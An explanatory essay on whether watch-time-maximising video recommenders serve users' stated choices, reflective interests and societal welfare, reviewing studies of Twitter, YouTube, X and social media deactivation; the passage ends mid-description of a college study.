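Milli, Belli and Hardt found another way to interpret a large amount of behaviour using a few explicit answers. They tried it on Twitter notifications that recommend a tweet. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, and few other actions show so clearly that a user did not want something. The method uses this button as an anchor, a signal whose meaning the designer fixes in advance, to infer what all the other behaviour means.

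1. The designers define value as a hidden yes-or-no variable, $V$. Either the user values the notification ($V=1$) or not ($V=0$), and nobody observes which.
2. They choose the anchor, $A$, and state what it means. Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value, so $P(V=1\mid A=1)=0$.
3. They draw a network of which variables affect which others. Value affects whether the user clicks, replies, lingers and so on. Clicking or opening the notification affects whether the user presses the button, because people often look at a tweet before rejecting it.
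4. They estimate how people treat notifications they do not value. Twitter had records of notifications sent at random and of others chosen by an algorithm. As a rough assumption, the designers took none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones to be valued.
5. They solve for the chance that a user valued a notification, given everything the user did with it.

The last step is easier to follow in a formula. Let $b$ be everything the user did apart from pressing the button, and let $c$ be the part of $b$ that affects the button directly, such as having clicked. Every press comes from somebody who did not value the notification, and once $c$ and $V$ are fixed the rest of $b$ makes no difference to the chance of a press. It follows that

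$$P(V=0\mid b)=\frac{P(A=1\mid b)}{P(A=1\mid c,\,V=0)}$$

Suppose 2% of people who click on a notification they don't value press the button, but only 0.2% of people who click and then linger on the tweet press it. Then about 10% of those who lingered did not value the notification, and the other 90% did.

Milli, Belli and Hardt fitted the model to three days of Twitter data covering millions of users. The results depended heavily on step 3. When an earlier version left out the effect of clicking and opening on use of the button, most behaviour seemed to be evidence against value. Both versions used a starting probability of 0.5.

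| What the user did | Probability of value, without that effect | Probability of value, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watched a video in the tweet | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Lingered over 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Followed a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingered over 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

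The full model also weighted the same behaviour differently in different settings. If someone opened a notification from the phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability of value was 0.906. It was only 0.641 if they had clicked the notification inside the app, because they were already using Twitter and the notification probably hadn't caused the long visit. A watch-time objective counts the minutes equally in both cases.

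The method has weak points, most of which Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge. They kept the full model because its results matched what they expected, for instance that a retweet is better evidence of value than a click, so their expectations partly shaped the answer. Step 4 can also fail. If the algorithm that chose the notifications had learned to attract clicks, people would click more on them for reasons unrelated to value, and the model would wrongly treat clicks as evidence of value. Finally, the definition of value depends on the anchor. With "See less often" as the anchor, a notification has value roughly when the user wouldn't ask for fewer like it, which is a low standard, though one that users set themselves.

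### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement with stated choice directly. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

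Participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Readers felt worse about their opponents afterwards. They also reported feeling more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness, so the ranked timeline was not simply unpleasant.

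By users' own account, a ranking built on ten predicted kinds of engagement barely beat a weak baseline overall and did worse than it on politics. Defenders of engagement can fairly reply that if people see many more tweets and like each one a little more on average, the total amount they see of what they say they want could rise substantially.

The researchers also simulated a timeline based on the answers. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such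 hostility, the timeline contained much less of it and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side.

The simulation drew on only twenty tweets per person, about half of them selected by engagement ranking, so Twitter could have found better candidates. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Twitter's ranking also did not maximise watch time, although its ten signals included watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The audit is therefore indirect evidence about video. Its best-supported result is that ranking by engagement and ranking by stated choice can differ sharply on one kind of content while nearly agreeing overall.

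### Whether YouTube's buttons worked

The Twitter users answered a researcher's survey that had no effect on their feeds. YouTube's controls are supposed to affect what it recommends, and Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested them for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed an extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every recommended video. The extension randomly assigned each person one version of the button. In four versions, pressing the button sent YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In another, pressing it did nothing, and that group served as the comparison.

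Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 people from December 2021 to June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. The study counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had already rejected. Research assistants judged the resemblance of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a model trained to estimate similarity judged the rest of the roughly 163 million pairs.

By Mozilla's count, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with a button that did nothing. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. A YouTube spokeswoman told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because this could create echo chambers. The disagreement is therefore partly about what users are requesting when they press a button. Mozilla concedes that one rejection may not justify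 permanently suppressing everything similar, and that people's later viewing may have justified some of the recommendations.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a much better result for the same button using automated accounts instead of people. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as alt-right politics, and then repeatedly tried one way of removing it from its recommendations. Pressing "not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page on average. None of the methods significantly reduced recommendations on the topic beside a playing video.

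The gap between 11% and 88% probably comes from differences in how the two experiments were run. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly, always against the same topic, and didn't go on to watch related videos. Mozilla's volunteers rejected any videos they chose and otherwise used YouTube as usual, and Mozilla counted recommendations beside the player as well as on the home page. It seems that pressing the button repeatedly worked, at least on the home page, but pressing it occasionally had little effect. Of 300 American adults whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44% did not know that the "not interested" button existed. Both experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and YouTube may have changed its controls since.

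Even a perfect button of this kind would let viewers reject only what the recommender has already shown them. Mozilla criticises YouTube's controls as reactive for this reason. *Bonsai* describes an alternative in which users write what they want from a feed in plain language and the software builds the feed from that.

### Values on X

Users can also say what they want in general, rather than post by post. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people on X (formerly Twitter) re-rank their feeds by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and hedonism. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the weighted sum of a post's scores determined its rank. A post that scored 6 for caring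 would gain 6 points for a user who set caring to 1 and lose 6 for a user who set it to −1.

The researchers first checked that people could notice the re-ranking. In March 2025, 141 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then compared pairs of unlabelled feeds. Both feeds were made from posts that X had selected for them, but one kept X's order and the other was ranked by a value they held strongly. They picked out the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In July, another 250 participants set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 61.5% of the time.

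Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared X's own ranking with the rankings chosen by the 47 participants who could adjust all 19 weights, using four feeds per participant. Hedonism and stimulation were the most prominent values in X's order. Values with a personal focus had an average prominence score of 4.14, compared with 1.55 for values with a social focus. The average agreement between X's order and the participants' chosen order was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 reversed. The researchers conclude that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values that users want to see.

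That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A post's score depends only on the values in it, not on whether the user cares about the subject, knows the author or finds the post funny. A ranking that omits all of this would probably differ greatly from any feed people enjoy, including one they had built by hand. The researchers also asked participants which feed reflected their values, but not which one they would rather read. The ranking may not have caused the prominence of hedonism either, since people may simply post a lot of hedonistic material and there was no chronological feed for comparison. The experiment does show that people can state such wishes and often recognise the resulting feed, and that X's ranking did little to reflect them.

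### Objections to stated choice

Few people answer surveys or press buttons, which Milli, Carroll and colleagues give as the reason that engagement remains the main target for ranking on real platforms. The shortage of responses is a serious problem for building a recommender, because it needs a prediction for every user and every video. Both YouTube's model and the anchor method have to estimate the missing responses. Judging a recommender takes much less data. The Twitter audit needed only 806 people to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether its watch-time recommender matched users' stated choices, a company could pay a representative sample of a few thousand users to answer, which would also reduce the bias from relying on volunteers.

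People may also describe the person they would like to be. In the experiment on X, the weights that participants chose correlated moderately with their answers to the values questionnaire (0.39 on average). This could mean that they wanted a feed that fitted their values, or that they flattered themselves both in choosing the weights and in answering the questionnaire. A defender of watch time would say that people who claim to love documentaries but never finish one don't really love them.

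Asking about particular items helps here, because it is easier to approve of documentaries in general than to give five stars to one you have just found dull. YouTube's surveys and the Twitter audit both ask about items the user has seen. Valued watch time adds a further check, because a video earns credit only if people both watch it and rate it highly. If a user still asks for more documentaries after these checks, there is a case for taking the request at face value, even if the user rarely watches them. People join gyms in the same spirit, and a member's poor attendance would not entitle the gym to stop offering exercise.

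The hardest case for this benchmark is a user who is happy with falsehoods. Goodrow writes that someone may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them. YouTube demotes such material however highly users rate it. Its surveys suggest that this conflict is uncommon, since only a very small portion of viewers find borderline content satisfying. But a recommender that followed those viewers' ratings would keep recommending it to them.

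A supporter of stated choice can accept that, by this benchmark, the flat-earth viewer's recommender is aligned with him, because it gives him what he says he wants. Anyone who objects must be appealing to another standard, perhaps what he would want if he knew the facts, or how his beliefs affect other people. The same applies to the Twitter users whose preferred timelines left out their opponents. These cases are good reasons not to make stated choice the only benchmark, but they don't show that it is the wrong measure of what users say they want.

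### The verdict on the watch-time maximiser

The specified objective has no term for users' stated choices, but the model uses a press of "not interested" as data to forecast watch time. If people who press the button usually skip similar videos afterwards, the forecast falls and the recommender stops showing them, but if they watch such videos anyway, the forecast stays high and the videos keep appearing. The recommender therefore follows users' stated choices only when doing so produces at least as much watch time as ignoring them.

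By this benchmark, a watch-time recommender is misaligned with anyone who would watch what they have said they don't want. The fault is in the objective, so better engineering would not fix it, and the recommender would still be misaligned if the operator wanted only watch time. It is much less certain how much of a typical feed this affects. The Twitter audit suggests that the mismatch may be small for most content and larger for politics, but nobody has published a comparable audit of a pure watch-time recommender for video. By the same benchmark, the recommender is not misaligned with a viewer who gives five stars to everything she watches until two in the morning, even if on reflection she would rather have slept.

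## Users' reflective interests as the benchmark

A viewer can give every video five stars and still wish she had slept instead without contradicting herself, because her ratings are about single videos and her regret is about the whole evening. Judging the recommender by her reflective interest means asking what she would want from the evening if she thought it over.

### What someone would want on reflection

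The idea comes from philosophers who asked what makes something good for a person. People want some things only because they don't know better, so getting what she wants isn't always good for her. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it survives when the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. A craving for celebrity gossip would fail this test if it faded once the viewer clearly pictured how she feels after an hour of it.

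Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton holds that this makes them good for him. The standard is what the informed self would want for the actual self, not what the informed self would want to have. Someone who already knew everything would have no use for a video lecture on the French Revolution, but could still want her less informed self to watch it.

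Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes wants from wants about one's own wants. Two addicts may crave the same drug, but one hates the craving and the other is content with it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction also explains how, by this benchmark, a recommender can be misaligned for one user and not for another with an identical watch history. Both may watch the same sports highlights, for example, while only one wishes they had less of a hold on her.

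In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought a similar standard into public policy. They wanted to arrange choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". Under this standard, a person's reflective interest can differ from what a third party thinks is good for them. Suppose a doctor recommends eight hours of sleep, but a viewer who fully understands the effects of tiredness decides that late-night horror films are worth it. A recommender that supplies the films serves her reflective interest, even if the doctor is right about her health. The benchmark also differs from stated choice, because people can say what they want without having thought about it.

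*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) offers a version of reflective interests suited to recommenders. It defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control.

### An impulsive self and a deliberating self

Nobody can observe what a user would want under ideal conditions, but researchers can model how far her behaviour might depart from it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) divides the user into an impulsive self and a deliberating self, and counts only the deliberating self's preferences as hers. The company in the paper's model wants to make her happy but can observe only what she does, so any harm comes from misreading her behaviour rather than from a conflict between her happiness and the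 company's profits.

A session goes as follows.

1. The deliberating self decides whether to open the app. She can predict how the impulsive self will behave.
2. Each video appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. If it appeals, the user goes straight on to the next video.
3. If it doesn't appeal, the deliberating self decides whether to stay.
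4. While she is still interested, a video is worth $\bar v$ to her on average. After each one, her interest continues with probability $q$, the content's span. Once her interest has ended, further videos are worth nothing to her.
5. Every video also costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time.

Her interest lasts for $1/(1-q)$ videos on average, and the impulsive self then keeps her there for another $p/(1-p)$. If she opens the app, the expected number of videos $T$ and her expected net utility $S$ are

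$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression is negative, she doesn't open the app and both quantities are zero. (This $q$ has nothing to do with the daily chance of leaving in the earlier formula for an operator's long-term viewing.)

Suppose that $W=1$, $\bar v=3$ and $q=0.8$, and that each video lasts 4 minutes. The company changes only the moreishness of what it shows.

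| Moreishness $p$ | Videos per session | Minutes per session | User's net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 24 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 36 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 56 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, her viewing nearly triples and she loses nine-tenths of the benefit. Each extra video comes after her interest has ended, so it leaves her one unit worse off. At a moreishness of 0.95, a session would average 24 videos and give her a net loss of 9 units, so she stops opening the app. The company would see viewing rise steadily and then fall to zero.

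Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when value and span stay fixed, the moreishness that maximises viewing leaves the user with zero utility. This weakens the argument that a far-sighted operator will look after its users. The risk that a user might leave only stops the operator from making her worse off than she would be without the app.

Even that protection depends on her predicting her own behaviour correctly. If she thought moreishness was 0.8 when it was really 0.95, she would expect to gain 6 units from each visit but would lose 9 on average, and she would keep opening the app until she noticed her mistake.

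Some moreishness may be good for her, since gripping videos are often better. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that $\bar v=3+p$. Her utility is then highest at a moreishness of about 0.55, where she watches about 6 videos and gains about 11.5 units. A watch-time maximiser would raise moreishness to about 0.94, where she watches nearly 20 videos and gains nothing.

Content with a longer span but lower value can also raise viewing at the user's expense, even without any impulsive watching. Suppose that moreishness is zero, and compare one clear repair video worth 8 units with a rambling series that averages five parts worth 2 units each. If the time spent on each video is worth 1 unit, the user gains 7 units from the single video and 5 from the series, but the series gets five times as many views.

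The number of thumbnails on a page also affects which self chooses. In a version of the model for pages of thumbnails, the user immediately takes any video that appeals to the impulsive self. If each of 20 thumbnails has a 10% chance of appealing to it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. A longer page gives the deliberating self better options but makes it less likely to be the one choosing.

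Maximising engagement works well in the model if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A company can't tell from session lengths alone whether its videos meet these conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also asking people how long they meant to stay and counting how many open the app, because longer sessions among fewer users are a warning sign.

### What it costs to steer the recommender

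The user in this model can only stay or leave. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) also lets her refuse videos to teach the algorithm what she really wants. In that model, her deliberating self decides whether to start a video, and her impulsive self decides how long to watch.

Suppose one kind of video holds a user for 20 minutes and is worth 8 points to her, while another holds her for 8 minutes and is worth 10. An algorithm that maximises minutes will offer the first kind as long as she accepts it. To make the second kind yield more minutes, she has to accept the first less than 40% of the time, losing 8 points whenever she refuses. The threshold is 40% because 40% of 20 minutes is 8 minutes.

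Her prospects also depend on other users. If enough of them are happy with the tempting videos, partial refusal won't separate her from the crowd, and she has to refuse completely. Writing $r_a$ for the reward from the tempting video and $r_b$ for the reward from the better one, Shirali shows that refusing is worthwhile only if she plans over a horizon longer than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

When the tempting video is worth 8 points and the alternative is worth 10, the user has to look 5 videos ahead. She gives up 8 points on the first video and gains 2 on each of the next four, so she only breaks even. If the tempting video were worth 9 points, she would have to look 10 videos ahead. A user with a shorter horizon accepts whatever she is offered, so her behaviour serves the algorithm's objective.

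A button that takes her a little effort to press makes this easier, because she can signal her dislike without giving up the whole video. If the effort of pressing it subtracts 0.2 points, the required horizon in the example falls from 5 videos to 3.5.

Shirali assumes that users know what each video is worth to them and that the algorithm knows users' strategies. One clear signal can be enough in this model, but real users have a harder job. YouTube's "not interested" button did little for Mozilla's volunteers. A recommender that served users' reflective interests only when they worked hard to signal them would still fall short for anyone too tired or busy to do so.

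### How much of their viewing people would give up

The best evidence on the size of the problem comes from a 2020 experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. About 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists paid a random group to cut their use for about three weeks. They gave another random group a tool for setting their own daily limits, which came with no payment for using less.

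The payments reduced use by about 39% while they lasted, and some of the reduction persisted afterwards, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The limits reduced use by about 16%. This second result is more relevant to reflective interest, because a person with no self-control problem has no reason to restrict herself in advance. Allcott and colleagues also found signs that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so the mistaken user who keeps opening an app that leaves her worse off is plausible.

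They combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure depends on the model as well as the experiment, since nobody observed these people without self-control problems. It also covers every reason for overuse, including boredom and notifications, so the recommender's share must be smaller. SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a Stanford news article, reports that participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate, which fits the estimate.

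Media use seems unusually hard to resist. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites a study in which people reconstructed their day and reported giving in to media temptations 76% of the time, the highest rate for any temptation. The figure counts only occasions when watching already conflicted with another goal, so it doesn't measure how much of their viewing people regretted.

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found that regret after a social media session was related only about half as strongly to the session's length as to the gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they stayed. Regret was also greater when the session displaced something people valued, such as sleep or work. These findings fit the two-selves model well. In that model, the unwanted part of a session is the $p/(1-p)$ videos after interest has ended, and the user loses the value of what they could have been doing instead.

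A recommender could stop a session in time if it could predict that the user would regret it. In a study using data from phones and smartwatches, the predicted risk of regret was higher for a regretted session than for an unregretted one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the predictions met a conventional standard of accuracy for only about a quarter of users. A simple time limit would be a poor substitute because it would interrupt people who had planned a long evening of films.

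### Recommending for reflection

An operator could drop watch time and recommend whatever its users would value most on reflection. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, show that this can fail because users may choose something more tempting instead. One of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there were fewer alternatives.

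In their model, each option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. People choose by a weighted mix of the two and give more weight to enrichment when they rate something afterwards. The example below weights enrichment at 0.25 and temptation at 0.75.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
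| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science video | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

The user will turn down the documentary and leave, but she will stay for the popular science video. If she would otherwise use the other app, the recommender should show the video, which gives her 6 units of enrichment, compared with 1 from the app. If she would otherwise study, the video leaves her 3 units worse off than studying would, so the recommender should offer the documentary so that she leaves to study. Serving her reflective interest therefore requires information about what she would otherwise be doing, and sometimes requires letting her leave. A watch-time maximiser would show the video in both cases.

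Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users choosing among 250 items and found that a recommender built on this principle gave them more enrichment than four alternatives. When activities outside the platform were worse than its content, even recommending by clicks beat recommending by enrichment alone. Their method did similarly well on films from MovieLens, a site where people rate films. But the simulated users followed the model's rules, and the MovieLens test combined real ratings with simulated choices. The results show that the method works if people behave as they do in the model, but they don't measure how much regret real viewers feel.

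Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, and tested it in a tiny field study with real viewers. Compass prompts people to reflect while they watch. For example, if someone dislikes a video after watching several like it, Compass suggests adding that subject to a list of things to avoid. It removes videos that match the list. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match a subject the person wants more of, Compass plays and likes such videos in a background tab so that YouTube's recommender will respond. It can also insert them directly. Compass in effect steers the recommender for users, whereas Shirali's user has to steer it herself.

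Fifteen people took part over 10 days, in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass, and seven used a version in which they could write the same kinds of preferences but had to remember to update and apply them.

| Measure | Compass (8 people) | Comparison (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feed matching subjects they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those subjects | 58.7% | 21.0% |
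| Average number of times each person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |

The differences are large, but Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because the sample was small. They recruited participants through personal connections at a university. Compass is also designed to supply videos that match people's lists, so a feed with more of those videos shows that the software works, not that its users had fewer regrets. The Compass group rated their time as better spent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the preferences they wrote were about subjects, such as "Beatles History", and few were about pace or compulsive use. The study therefore provides little evidence about viewers who like every video but want to stop watching.

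### Is there a true preference to find?

All this work assumes that people have preferences that their behaviour distorts but that a careful researcher could recover. Economists call this recovery "preference purification". In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that it relies on an odd picture of human beings, in which a rational agent is trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, removing the errors the shell causes would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. They doubt that psychology gives any reason to believe in such an agent.

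This objection applies to video recommendations. Suppose a viewer watches whichever of two videos, one on cookery and one on travel, is at the top of the page. Even with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, she might still want whichever she sees first, without making any mistake in reasoning. There may then be no fact about which video she really prefers, but the recommender still has to put one of them at the top.

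Robert Sugden has proposed a different standard. Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's book as an attempt to replace utilitarianism in economics with contractarianism, which justifies arrangements by what individuals could agree to. Sugden holds that people have an interest in being free to get what they want, whether or not their wants are consistent. A recommender would do well by this standard if it offered a wide choice and made leaving easy, and nobody would have to decide which of its users' wants were authentic.

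*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without any inner agent. For example, a viewer may intend to be asleep by eleven, know that another video will make this impossible, and start the video anyway. An observer can see that her attitudes conflict without assuming that she has a wiser inner self.

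The weakness of this reply is that she could also restore consistency by giving up her bedtime. Her behavior at other times can help show which attitude she would keep. If she sets a limit every Sunday, leaves it in place all week and renews it, that is good evidence that she would keep the bedtime. But the bedtime may have been the passing whim if she sets the limit once and deletes it the next evening without regret.

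The objection therefore holds in some cases but not others. Reflection may never settle whether she prefers cookery or travel, and a recommender can't be misaligned with a preference that doesn't exist, but reflection can settle that she wants to stop at eleven. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach it attacks, so its criticism may not apply to everyone who thinks informed preferences matter.

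### Paternalism

Even if reflective interests exist, someone has to judge what they are. A company that hides soap operas because it thinks a viewer would, on reflection, prefer documentaries treats her like a child. It may also confuse its own taste, or its commercial interest, with her better judgement.

Judging a recommender by users' reflective interests doesn't give the company permission to override their choices. One can believe that someone would be happier in another job without having any right to resign on her behalf. The remedy can also leave the decision with the user, as the limits in the 2020 experiment did. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recommend that policymakers consider measures that help people act on their own long-run preferences. The company influences users whatever it does, since a watch-time maximiser already chooses every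 video on the page for a reason they never agreed to.

A harder version of the charge is that the benchmark favours one of a person's conflicting preferences over another. A viewer may want another video at midnight and wish at seven the next morning that she had stopped, and it is not obvious why the later preference should count for more. By morning she no longer has to give up the video, and she may be applying a puritanical standard that she would reject on holiday. This doubt would be serious if she objected only the next day, but people in *Before You Scroll Again* described knowing during a session that they were watching for longer than they had planned, and carrying on anyway. When a viewer's plan beforehand, judgement at the time and regret afterwards all favour stopping, little supports continuing except the pull of the next video.

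### How far the recommender falls short

If a user would watch for an hour after she meant to stop, and would still come back the next day, a watch-time objective counts the extra hour as a success. Judged by her reflective interests, a recommender that maximises watch time is therefore misaligned with her.

We don't know how many users are in her position. Gamba and colleagues say it is unresolved whether watch time systematically promotes videos that people don't value in retrospect. The 31% estimate suggests that unwanted use is common on platforms that already mix watch time with other signals, but no experiment has compared a pure watch-time recommender with one built for reflective interests. The case is strongest for how long people watch, because intentions and regrets are easiest to measure there, and weaker for what they watch, because people may often have no definite preference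 for reflection to reveal.

Some viewers, on careful reflection, would still choose to stay up watching until 2 a.m., and the recommender is aligned with them by this standard. If one of them then drives to work half asleep, that viewer also endangers people who have never used the app.

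## Societal welfare as the benchmark

The people who share the road with that viewer gain nothing from the late night, and nobody asked them if they would accept the risk. If neither the operator nor the viewer cares about them, all three earlier benchmarks leave them out. Korinek and Balwit's social alignment includes them because it covers everyone a system affects.

### From a welfare function to a partial ordering

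Korinek and Balwit begin with an ideal that they don't expect anyone to achieve. They assume that society has complete preferences, meaning it can rank any two options or call them equally good, and that society itself builds, runs and controls the system. Society would then be the operator, and only the difficulties of direct alignment would remain.

A social welfare function turns such preferences into a formula. It gives every option a score, and society prefers the option with the highest one. If $u_i$ is the welfare of person $i$, two standard versions are

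$$W_{\text{sum}}=\sum_i u_i,\qquad W_{\text{min}}=\min_i u_i$$

A utilitarian measure of societal welfare adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight. A Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, considers only the worst-off person. Suppose a video service has to choose among three ranking policies, and its choice affects only three people.

| Policy | Frequent viewer | Occasional viewer | Non-user | Sum | Lowest |
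|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | −3 | 13 | −3 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 4 | −4 | 6 | −4 |

Policy A scores higher on the utilitarian function, even though it harms the non-user, because the viewers gain more than the non-user loses. Policy B scores higher on the Rawlsian function. A recommender can therefore impose an externality without being misaligned with society. For Korinek and Balwit, social alignment means giving externalities their proper weight, not eliminating them.

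The ideal is out of reach partly because companies, not societies, run recommenders, and partly because people disagree. Condorcet's circular majorities are one example of the second difficulty, and in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it is general. With three or more options, no method except letting one person dictate the result can always combine people's rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as ranking A above B whenever everybody does.

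Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering, which ranks two options only if people generally agree on which is better. In the example, all three people are better off under A or B than under C, so they can agree to reject C without settling whether A is better than B. If C brings the most watch time, a watch-time maximiser will choose it and violate social alignment, while an operator that chose A or B would not.

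In real cases, somebody usually profits from the bad policy, if only the operator's shareholders. If one dissenter could block agreement, almost no recommender would count as misaligned with society. Korinek and Balwit allow near-universal agreement as a standard, which extends the ordering to more choices, but they don't say how much agreement is enough. They think society will generally agree, for instance, that saving lives is good and that active discrimination against minorities is bad. Rights are a common way to record such agreement because they protect certain interests and leave people free to disagree about the rest.

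### How a feed can please its users and still fail

A video service can harm others through what its users do, even if every user gives it five stars and never regrets using it. For example, YouTube lists the claim that orange juice can cure cancer as misinformation. A man who enjoys a video making that claim might persuade his sick mother, who has never used the site, to refuse treatment.

A viewer's false beliefs about economic policy do him almost no harm, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. He might reasonably prefer an entertaining falsehood to a dull report, even after thinking it over. If millions of people make the same choice, everybody has to live under the laws that result.

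A recommender also affects the people who make videos, because its ranking rule largely determines who finds an audience. Not every loss to a creator counts against it, though. Korinek and Balwit point out that companies in fierce competition impose large costs on each other, and that society accepts this as long as consumers benefit and the companies obey the law. On this view, the owner of a cookery channel has no reason to complain about losing viewers to a better one. A creator who has to stretch a 3-minute explanation to 20 minutes because the ranking rule rewards watch time has more reason to complain, since viewers may not benefit either.

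Some of these external effects are good. Someone who learns first aid from a video may later save a stranger. A watch-time maximiser does not count that benefit either, and would rank a short first-aid video below a longer one that teaches nothing.

### The collective trap

People may also use a platform mainly because everyone around them does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users of TikTok and Instagram would prefer that the platforms didn't exist. The usual way to value a free service is to ask how much someone would have to be paid to give it up, which assumes that the service doesn't affect people who don't use it.

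Let $u(1,X)$ be a person's welfare from using a free platform when a fraction $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ her welfare from staying away. If nobody uses the platform, her welfare is $u(0,0)=0$. She is in a trap when

$$u(1,X)>u(0,X)\quad\text{and}\quad u(1,X)<0$$

The first condition means she would rather use the platform than be the only person without it. The second means she would be better off if nobody had it. Both can hold only if $u(0,X)$ is negative, meaning that other people's use harms her when she does not use the platform herself.

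To measure these quantities, Bursztyn and colleagues recruited students at American colleges in 2023 and asked them to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks.

1. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate alone, while everyone else carried on.
2. They asked how much the student would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at the college to deactivate for money.
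3. They asked the student to choose whether all participating students, including the student answering, should deactivate. Depending on the answer, they then found out how much the student would pay to bring this about, or how much the student would need to accept it.

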